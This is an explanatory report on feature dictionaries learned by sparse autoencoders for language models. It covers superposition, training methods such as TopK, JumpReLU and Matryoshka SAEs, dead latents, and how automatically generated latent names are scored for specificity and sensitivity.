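# Feature dictionaries for language models and how to test their coverage of concepts

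## What is a feature dictionary, and what would it mean for one to cover a model's concepts?

A feature dictionary is a list of directions in a language model's internal activity. Researchers hope that each direction represents something a person can name, such as a city, a bug in code or a flattering tone. Feature dictionaries are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a trained network produces its output. Anyone who uses a dictionary to monitor or edit a model needs to know its coverage, meaning how many of the model's concepts it includes, because a person who relies on the dictionary alone will miss the concepts it lacks.

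### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all such models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. A transformer first converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer then adds another vector to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the channel through which all the layers communicate. Each layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights. The stream has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

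An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. If the vector has 4,000 numbers, it is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space gives each of the 4,000 numbers a fixed weight, such as a large weight for the 7th, a small one for the 312th, and a negative one for the 2,050th. To measure how far an activation points in a direction, we multiply each number in the activation by its weight and add up the products. If the direction represents French text, a large total suggests that the passage is in French.

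The MLP, or feed-forward, layers of a transformer contain neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, which typically cuts negative values to zero or close to it. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, neurons are a natural place to look for meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behavior, so the stream's individual numbers are not a natural place to look.

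Neurons turned out to be hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to fetch web pages) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. If most neurons are like this, a reader learns very little from knowing that one has fired. Some researchers have recently argued, however, that neurons are easier to interpret than such examples suggest.

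### Two hypotheses

Dictionary learning relies on two hypotheses about how networks store information. The evidence for them is stronger in some settings than in others.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a neural network represents features, or properties of its input, as directions in activation space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) argues that this format suits neural networks because most of their computation is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature stored this way in a single step.

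Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that this argument conflates. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that each feature can be read back with a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. A network could have linear representation without linear accessibility if reading a feature back took a more complex procedure than a weighted sum.

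Versions of the linear representation hypothesis also differ in how much of a network they describe. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always say that it doesn't cover whichever feature turned out not to be linear. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of test data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same.

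Under the superposition hypothesis, a network can also store more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Using these directions causes interference, which means that when one feature is present, others seem slightly present too. Elhage and colleagues showed this trade-off in very small networks that had to represent five features with two numbers. When all five features were always present, a network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 registers at about 0.31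 on each neighbour. A nonlinear function can filter out a signal that small, provided that the neighbours are rarely present at the same time.

Rarity also limits interference in large spaces. If at most *k* features are present at once, each with a strength of at most 1, and any two feature directions overlap by less than ε/*k*, then the interference on any one reading stays below ε. Garg and colleagues use this to derive that, for a fixed error, a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough to store *m* features and read them back linearly. They also prove that a much smaller number would not be enough. For a fixed *k*, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

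These results show that superposition happens in toy networks, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their findings applied to real ones. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they can arise without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that features at right angles to each other will produce polysemantic neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neurons' axes. Training can also favor a polysemantic neuron because it lowers the loss. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each of which calls for a different next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82, if the neuron fires for only one feature, and ln 2, about 0.69, if it fires for two.

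### An activation as a sparse sum

If both hypotheses hold, an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, and one can try to recover the stock from many recorded activations. The equation behind nearly all feature dictionaries expresses this:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₘ(x)·dₘ

Here x is the activation, and b is a constant vector, the same for every token, that represents what all activations have in common. The number of dictionary entries is m, and this report calls each entry a latent. Each dᵢ is the direction of one latent, scaled to length 1. Each fᵢ(x) is a non-negative number that gives the strength of latent i on this token. The equation uses ≈ because the sum leaves something out. It is sparse because almost all of the fᵢ(x) are zero on any given token. For a token in a sentence about subway fares in Manhattan, the non-zero part might be 6 times a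 "large city" direction, plus 4 times a "New York State" direction, plus 2 times a "public transport" direction.

In practice the sums are longer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

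The equation is older than language models. In 1996, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field) described small patches of nature photographs as weighted sums of basis functions, and searched for a set of functions that could rebuild each patch from only a few of its members. The resulting functions looked like short edges, each with its own position, orientation and scale, much like the patterns that simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to. The method also allowed more basis functions than dimensions, which superposition requires. After *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared, Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* revived the idea for neural networks. Conjecture's researchers made artificial activations from known directions, twice as many as there were dimensions,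 and a sparse autoencoder (a small network that learns both the directions and the rule for their strengths) recovered the directions closely. The results on a small language model looked different enough that the researchers called for more experiments. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) dates the first convincing dictionaries for small language models to late 2023. Bricken and colleagues produced one of them from 8 billion activations of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and studied 4,096 of its latents closely.

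### Three meanings of coverage

Templeton and colleagues use New York City to show how a dictionary can cover something that has no entry of its own. People mean three different things when they say a dictionary covers a concept, and the same example distinguishes them.

*Single-latent coverage* means that one latent is active where the text concerns the concept, such as New York City, and inactive elsewhere. To check this, a researcher collects labelled examples and scores how well each latent detects the concept, usually by the F1 score, which is high only if the latent has few false positives and misses few cases. The best latent's score is the concept's score. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses this measure on dictionaries for image models.

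*Combined coverage* means that a few latents together pick out the concept. In Templeton and colleagues' example, one latent stands for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state". Neither is a good detector of New York City alone, because the first is also active on Chicago and the second on Albany. Requiring both to be active rules out those cities, though not Buffalo if the threshold for "large" is low. Latents can also combine as alternatives. A dictionary might have separate latents for the city's restaurants, politics and subway, and text is about New York City if any of them is active. To handle concepts split in this way, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* adds latents one at a time, choosing each to complement those already picked.

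Combined coverage is easy to inflate. A dictionary of 34 million latents contains more than 500 trillion pairs, and some of them will match almost any short list of examples by chance. If any number of latents can be combined, the result is effectively a new classifier trained on the dictionary's output, and its success may depend little on the individual latents. Combined coverage is therefore meaningful only when reported with the number of latents allowed, the rule for combining them, and a score on examples not used to choose the combination.

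Latents also may not combine as neatly as the city example suggests. If they did, the latents active on "shovel" would stay active on "yellow shovel", with those for yellow added. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this with 200 nouns, putting up to five adjectives in front of each and recording the latents active on the noun itself. As the description grew, latents active on the bare noun became inactive, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. A pair of latents that identifies a city in one sentence may therefore not identify it in a longer one.

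*Reconstruction* means that the sum on the right of the equation comes close to the activation on the left. Researchers commonly measure it by explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the sum reproduces. In Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries, it was at least 65%. If the reconstruction is accurate, it preserves whatever the activation contained about New York City, even if nobody can say which latents carry that information. High reconstruction by itself proves little about concepts. A dictionary with two entries for each number in the activation, one pointing up its axis and one pointing down, rebuilds every activation perfectly but explains nothing, since it only copies the original numbers. Requiring sparsity rules out this dictionary, because about half of its entries are active on every token. Conversely, a dictionary may contain an excellent latent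 for New York City and still lose much of the rest of the activation.

### Concepts, features and latents

Here, a concept is a property of text that a person can describe. A feature is a property that the model represents, whether or not anyone has found it. A latent is an entry in a trained dictionary, and it may or may not match a concept or a feature. Bolik and colleagues distinguish features from latents in the same way, but Bricken and colleagues call the latents themselves features, as do Templeton and colleagues. Garg and colleagues use "feature" to mean any function of the text, which can exist without a model.

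The concepts people look for in a model can differ from the features it uses. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and others on a small model trained on records of games of Othello, a board game. The experimenters used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read one property from a model's activations. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. An observer who looked only for "black" and "white" would have concluded that the model tracked the board poorly.

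People can list concepts such as the chemical elements or large cities, but nobody can list a model's features, partly because there is no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which would include a meaningless blend of "cat" and "car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude any that a model has discovered and people have not, such as a chemical structure that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might use before any chemist recognised it. They preferred the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular. "Concept" is not much better defined. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and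 Neuron Interpretation*, consider a principled definition still lacking and propose treating a concept as a set of examples, so that one can compare the set a person has in mind with the set a model induces.

Even with a definition, researchers would have to infer the features from activations or weights, and finding a property in an activation does not show that the model uses it. A probe may detect the property correctly even if the later layers don't use it. To show that the model uses the property, researchers have to change the activation and observe a matching change in the output. There may also be no definite list of features. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that under a precise form of the linear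 representation hypothesis, and with sufficiently varied inputs, one set of basic features underlies the activations and no other set is equally economical. The proof does not give the number of features, which they expect to be very large. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate for Claude 3 Sonnet either, and thought it quite likely that their 34 million latents fell short by orders of magnitude.

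## How does a sparse autoencoder learn a dictionary?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in an activation, computes a strength for each latent in its dictionary, and rebuilds the activation from the few latents with nonzero strength. Training adjusts the SAE until the rebuilt activations come close to the originals. Training doesn't use a list of concepts, so a concept gets a latent only if having one helps the SAE rebuild activations from few latents. The details of training therefore affect which concepts the dictionary covers.

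### The training loop

Researchers first choose where in the model to record activations. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, because the stream has fewer numbers per token than the MLP layers and because they expected abstract features in the middle of the model. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) recorded activations five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4, where they hoped to find many features without being too close to the final prediction. Researchers then run the model on billions of tokens of text and record one activation per token.

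Most groups rescale the activations before training. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a set of open dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, explains that raw activation sizes can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers, so settings that suit one layer would fail at another. Some groups also discard extreme activations, which often occur on the first token of a text.

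The first half of the SAE is the encoder. For each latent i it has a list of weights eᵢ, as long as the activation, and a single number cᵢ called a bias. The latent's score is the weighted sum of the numbers in the activation x, plus the bias. A function called ReLU then replaces negative scores with zero, which gives the latent's strength:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

The second half, the decoder, uses these strengths to compute the sparse sum, which gives the rebuilt activation x̂:

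x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₘ(x)·dₘ

The loss measures how badly the SAE has done:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The first term is the squared error, summed over all the numbers in the activation. The second is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the strengths. A larger λ gives a sparser but less accurate result. Counting the active latents would be a more direct penalty, but the count changes in jumps, so training would have no slope to follow.

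An SAE could halve the L1 penalty without changing x̂ by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by keeping each direction dᵢ at length 1. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

After each batch of activations, the training procedure calculates how a small change in each weight and bias would affect the loss, then adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. McDougall and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens, and Gao and colleagues mostly used batches of 131,072. The networks can be large despite their simple design. With 4,000 numbers per activation and a million latents, the encoder and decoder together have about 8 billion weights.

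Olshausen and Field's older method searched for the best strengths for each image patch, whereas an SAE computes them in a single step. Shi and colleagues explain that researchers restricted the encoder in this way so that it would resemble operations available to the model. Proponents of this argument did not test whether the resemblance produces better dictionaries.

### Three directions in a plane

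A small example shows how the single step can go wrong. Suppose each activation has two numbers, so it is a point in a plane, and the dictionary has three directions of length 1, d₁, d₂ and d₃, at 120 degrees to each other. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder (eᵢ = dᵢ), and every bias is zero. The overlap between any two directions, found by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results, is cos 120°, or −½.

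If the activation is 2d₁, the three scores are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into strengths of 2, 0 and 0, so the decoder returns 2d₁, the original activation.

If the activation is d₁ + d₂, the first latent scores 1 from d₁ and −½ from d₂, for a total of ½. The second latent also scores ½, and the third scores −1, so the strengths are ½, ½ and 0. The decoder returns ½d₁ + ½d₂. The right latents are active and the output points in the right direction, but it is half the size it should be.

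The error comes from interference in the encoder, since the dictionary could rebuild the activation perfectly with strengths of 1 and 1. ReLU removes negative interference from latents that should be inactive, as it did for 2d₁, but it can't remove interference from a latent that should be active. Other encoder weights wouldn't solve the problem. The three directions add up to zero, so with no bias, any one latent's scores for them must also add up to zero. If the first latent scores 1 on d₁, its scores on d₂ and d₃ must total −1, so at least one of those directions will lower the latent's strength when it appears together with d₁. Adding a bias wouldn't solve it either, because the latent would then give the wrong strength for either d₁ or 2d₁ on its own.

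The error shrinks as the directions get closer to perpendicular. With an overlap of −0.05, the two latents would each have a value of 0.95 instead of ½. But a real activation may contain hundreds of features, and their small interferences add up.

### Shrinkage, and how to decide which latents are active

The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, an error in which the SAE underestimates the strength of features. Suppose that only one feature is present, with strength s, and that its latent has exactly the right direction. If the latent's activation is f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = s − λ/2. For example, with λ = 1 and s = 4, the best value of f is 3.5. The SAE underestimates every feature stronger than λ/2 by that same amount, and gives weaker features an activation of zero.

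Gao and colleagues tested whether training pushes the strengths of active latents too low. They froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then adjusted only the strengths to get the best possible reconstruction. The strengths tended to rise in SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, which suggests that training had pushed them too low, but not in SAEs trained without it. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap in reconstruction accuracy between the two kinds, so the L1-trained SAEs must also have had worse directions or chosen worse latents to activate.

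A ReLU encoder uses one number both to decide whether a latent is active and to set its strength. In the pentagon of five features from *Toy Models of Superposition*, when one feature is present at strength 1, ReLU would leave its two neighbours active at 0.31. Lowering every bias to −0.31 would turn the neighbours off, but it would also reduce the reading for the feature that is present from 1 to 0.69.

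*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) replaced ReLU with JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold. JumpReLU sets scores below the threshold to zero and leaves scores above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.4, the pentagon's neighbours are set to 0 and the real feature stays at 1. But a feature present at a strength of 0.3 would also be set to 0.

JumpReLU SAEs also penalise the number of active latents directly, replacing the L1 penalty with λ times the count. A count has no slope, but the average loss over many tokens changes smoothly as a threshold moves. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of this average from tokens whose scores fall in a narrow window around the threshold. The threshold rises if activating the latent on these borderline tokens reduces the squared error by less than λ, and falls if it reduces the error by more.

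This method makes it hard to choose the sparsity in advance, because the researcher sets λ and finds out later how many latents are active. McDougall and colleagues therefore changed the penalty so that it grows with the square of the difference between the number of active latents and a target. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also tend to produce some latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and these are usually harder to interpret. McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty on latents that are active too often, which could eliminate them.

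Gated SAEs, which appeared a few months before JumpReLU SAEs, also separate these two decisions, using one calculation to determine whether a latent is active and another to determine its strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that a gated SAE whose two calculations share their weights is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE. Gated SAEs kept the L1 penalty, though, and needed an extra loss term to train properly.

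A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores on each token, sets the rest to zero and trains only to reduce the squared error, with no sparsity penalty. Removing the penalty prevents shrinkage, and setting k lets researchers choose L0 (the average number of active latents) directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. TopK does not remove interference between active latents, so with k = 2 the three-direction example would still come out at half size. It also uses the same number of latents for every token, regardless of how much information the activation contains.

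*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxed this limit by sharing it across a batch. With 4,096 tokens and k = 32, the SAE keeps the 131,072 highest scores in the whole batch, regardless of which tokens they belong to. In the paper's tests, some tokens got a single latent and others more than 80. The marker that begins each text, whose activation contains little information, got very few. After training, BatchTopK uses one fixed threshold for all latents, so that the result for one text doesn't depend on the others in its batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

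Each group's tests favored its own method, at least slightly. Gao and colleagues found that TopK performed best overall. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU rebuilt activations from Gemma 2 9B at least as accurately as TopK at the same sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat both TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK rebuilt activations more accurately than JumpReLU but, except at the sparsest setting, did more damage to the model's predictions when the rebuilt activations replaced the originals. The evidence that all these designs improve on the original L1 version is stronger than the evidence for any ranking among them. Accuracy at a given sparsity also doesn't show whether a dictionary has found the true features. Checking that requires tests where researchers already know what the true features are.

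### Dead latents

Many latents in a large dictionary may never be active. Researchers usually call a latent dead if it hasn't been active on any of 10 million tokens. An inactive latent contributes nothing to x̂, so small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, and the gradient for those weights is zero. A latent that stops being active can therefore stay inactive.

Early projects periodically restarted dead latents with new weights. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without any countermeasures, and that two changes prevented most of these deaths. They initialized each latent's encoder weights to point in the same direction as its decoder weights, so that each latent started out detecting the pattern it would add to the reconstruction. They also added an auxiliary loss, which trains the dead latents with the highest scores, typically about 512 of them, to reconstruct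 the error left by the active latents. This loss has a small weight, typically 1/32, and increases training compute by about 10%. With both changes, only 7% of the latents were dead in a dictionary of 16 million for GPT-4.

Dead latents make the size of a dictionary misleading. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead, which left roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live ones. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many live latents. It also had fewer live latents than the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, which had about 15 million.

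Shi and colleagues point out that a low death rate shows that most of the dictionary is in use, but that it takes further evidence to show that the live latents match the model's features. The usual definition of "dead" may also include some useful latents. A latent for something that occurs once in 50 million tokens would probably not activate in a sample of 10 million, even if it worked perfectly.

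### Keeping broad latents in a large dictionary

Making a dictionary larger can cause it to lose some of its broad concepts. With more latents, an SAE can often use fewer of them per token by replacing a general latent, such as one for punctuation, with several specific ones, or by letting a specific latent take over some of the general one's cases. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, address this by training several dictionaries nested inside one another, like Russian dolls.

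A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and reconstructs each activation several times. With sizes of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, for example, it reconstructs the activation once from the first 1,000 latents, once from the first 4,000 and once from all 16,000. The loss adds up the squared errors of all three reconstructions. Because the first 1,000 latents have to reconstruct activations reasonably well on their own, training pushes them to represent common, general features. If a punctuation latent among the first 1,000 stopped responding to commas because a later latent represented them, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct commas less accurately and the loss would rise.

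The method works with different activation functions. Bussmann and colleagues used BatchTopK for their experiments on Gemma 2 2B. Their Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than ordinary SAEs but kept more of their general latents intact. Slightly lower accuracy may be acceptable to someone who wants a dictionary with a latent for each familiar concept. The result also shows that the SAE with the lowest loss doesn't necessarily have the most useful latents.

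### Transcoders and crosscoders

Related networks learn dictionaries for more than a single activation. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its latents describe what the layer computes rather than what one activation contains. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output, which frees the latents to represent the nonlinear parts of the computation. A crosscoder learns one set of latents for activations from several layers or several models. This helps when a feature is spread across layers, because separate SAEs might each find only part of it. A cross-layer transcoder uses one set of latents to predict the outputs of many MLP layers. McDougall and colleagues trained all of these for Gemma 3, but they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

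### The size of real dictionaries

The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet all describe the same place in the model. Each explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active latents per token. The GPT-4 dictionary also covers one place. Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens and had to split it into 512 parts to fit on their hardware.

The large open releases of 2025 and 2026 have shorter dictionaries but cover many more places. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion weights in total. The SAEs, trained with JumpReLU and Matryoshka methods, cover all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, at three places in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The longest dictionaries have about a million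 latents and cover only the residual stream at four layers of each model (layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27-billion-parameter model). McDougall and colleagues also made versions for the chat models by continuing to train the existing SAEs on conversations.

In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published *Qwen-Scope*, a set of TopK dictionaries for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The dictionaries cover the residual stream at every layer, and almost all have a negligible number of dead latents. A month later, He, Wang and colleagues described JumpReLU dictionaries for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), and promised to release the weights in the following months.

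| Dictionaries | Places covered | Latents in each | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues, all layers | Attention output, MLP output and residual stream | 16K or 256K | 10 or 100 |
| McDougall and colleagues, four layers per model | Residual stream (the other two places have no 1-million version) | 16K, 64K, 256K or 1 million | 10, 50 or 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Residual stream, all layers | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 |
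| He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | Attention output, MLP output and residual stream, all layers | 16K or 65K | 80 or 160 |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Attention output, MLP output and residual stream, all layers | 16K | 80 |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Residual stream, layers 0 to 8 | 65K | 160 |

The active counts for the JumpReLU dictionaries are training targets, while TopK fixes those for *Qwen-Scope*. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, also lists SAEs for other open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

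The "millions" in He and colleagues' title is a total across many dictionaries. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers with three places each, so one 65K dictionary per place already gives about 5.5 million latents. These latents don't all represent different concepts, because a concept can appear at many layers. When McDougall and colleagues combined latents from separate SAEs to start training their multi-layer dictionaries, they found that latents from different layers often stood for more or less the same thing. They had to filter out the near-duplicates to get good coverage from a limited number of latents.

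## How do features get their names, and how are the names tested?

The latents in a trained dictionary don't come with names, so someone has to work out what each one stands for. A person can do this by reading the passages on which a latent is most active and looking for what they share, but can't do it for a million latents. Researchers therefore have one language model write the names and a second one test them.

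### Writing a name

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced this approach for neurons. They gave GPT-4 some passages on which a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL fired, and asked it for a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of a passage. OpenAI published descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports high error rates even among the most confident descriptions.

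Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to latents. They ran a model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they gave 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, to Llama 3.1 70B and asked it to describe the pattern. Naming a million latents this way would cost about $200. A latent that tracks something over several paragraphs will probably get a poor name, because the excerpts are too short to show the pattern.

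The choice of excerpts also affects the name. A model that is given only the excerpts with the strongest activations tends to write a narrow name that doesn't fit the weaker ones. If the excerpts are sampled from the whole range, the name is sometimes too vague to be useful.

### Testing a name on unseen text

For each of the three common scores, a second model is given the name and some new passages and has to predict the latent's activity. If the name is "idioms" and one passage describes somebody as "over the moon", the model should predict that the latent is active on that passage.

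In simulation, Bills and colleagues' method, the second model predicts how strongly the latent is active on each token. It should predict high values for "over the moon" and zeros elsewhere. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. In detection, the model only decides whether the latent is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, it sees the passage with some tokens marked and decides whether those are the tokens on which the latent is active.

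Paulo and colleagues proposed detection and fuzzing partly because simulation costs at least five times as much. They also asked people to rate how well 81 names fitted the text. Fuzzing scores agreed best with the human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

These scores can be too high for names that are too broad. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". If its name is just "the word stop", the second model will wrongly predict that it is active on "bus stop". A test with active passages and a few random ones may not include "bus stop", so the name can still score well. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) informally checked names by having language models turn them into search patterns and comparing the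 matches with the latents' activity. About half of the names matched almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

A name's score also depends on the size and balance of the test. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, uses 14 passages per latent, four chosen for their activations and ten at random. For a rare latent, a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time. The tests in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) are harder because, besides random inactive passages, they include up to 50 on which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. Two models from different developers each test the names the other wrote.

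Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a ranking. Their judge is given three passages on which a latent has low, medium and high activation, and must put them in order using only the latent's name. Guessing would succeed one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge succeeded 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents that contribute most to the total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The gap is small and didn't appear in gated or JumpReLU SAEs, but in most of the designs tested, the latents that contribute most had worse names, the opposite of what one would hope.

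Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that when models both write and test names, people have little chance to notice mistakes. They had three models name each of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 9B, computed three scores for each name, and built a tool that picks out cases for a person to check. The person decides whether the name or the latent is at fault. A name may miss a shared spelling pattern or topic, while a latent may have no pattern or may split a concept arbitrarily with another latent. A low score alone doesn't distinguish these failures. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a test that needs no name, in which the judge sees five passages and has to find the one on which the latent is inactive.

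### Specificity and sensitivity

A latent's name implies that the concept is present whenever the latent is active, which Templeton and colleagues call specificity. It also implies that the latent is active whenever the concept is present, which they call sensitivity. A latent can have high specificity but low sensitivity. The invented counts below are for a latent named "earthquakes" and 10,000 passages.

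| Invented counts | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage is about earthquakes | 95 | 405 | 500 |
| Passage is about something else | 5 | 9,495 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The latent is active on 100 passages, 95 of which are about earthquakes, so its precision (specificity) is 95%. But it is active on only 95 of the 500 earthquake passages, so its recall (sensitivity) is 19%. The F1 score is 0.32. Some researchers, including EleutherAI's, swap the two terms because they treat the name as a predictor of the latent's activity. By their definitions, the name has 95% recall and 19% precision, and is too broad.

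A detection test could easily miss the problem. Suppose it used 50 passages on which the latent is active and 50 random ones on which it isn't. Only about 4% of the inactive passages are about earthquakes, so the test would contain about two such passages. A judge that followed the name perfectly would score about 95%.

Templeton and colleagues measured specificity for four Claude 3 Sonnet latents with straightforward names: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. They had Claude 3 Opus grade how well the text fitted the name for about 1,000 activations of each latent. Text that strongly activated a latent fitted its name well, but the fit was looser at weak activations. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

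Templeton and colleagues considered several explanations for weak activations. The model might use a feature's strength to represent how confident it is that the concept is present, or how typical the example is. The SAE might have separated the features imperfectly, or interference from other features might have activated the latent slightly. The name might also be slightly wrong, with the error showing up mainly in borderline cases. They didn't determine which explanation was right, but they considered weak activations less important because strong ones have the most effect on the model's behavior. Someone who wants to use a latent to flag a concept still has to decide how weak an activation to ignore.

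Sensitivity was harder to measure than specificity, which requires only passages on which the latent is active, and researchers already have those. Measuring sensitivity requires a fair sample of passages about the concept, including any that the latent misses. A model asked to write such passages may produce only typical ones. The latent may also represent something narrower than its name and so be inactive on much of the text that fits the name. Templeton and colleagues did only a basic check. They found that the bridge latent was strongly active on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages.

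### Attempts to measure sensitivity

Two months later, Turner, Jermyn and Batson made a more thorough attempt in a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research. For each of the same four concepts, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the relevance of 160,000 passages. Too few passages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge to test its latent. The other three latents were inactive on most of the passages where their concepts were highly relevant. The brain-sciences latent was inactive on a passage about the regrowth of nerve fibres, and the tourist-attractions latent was inactive on a description of Angkor Wat. Other latents were often active where these were not, including one that was most active on text very close to the word "brain". Several latents may therefore represent brain science together, but the researchers couldn't account for every clear instance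 this way.

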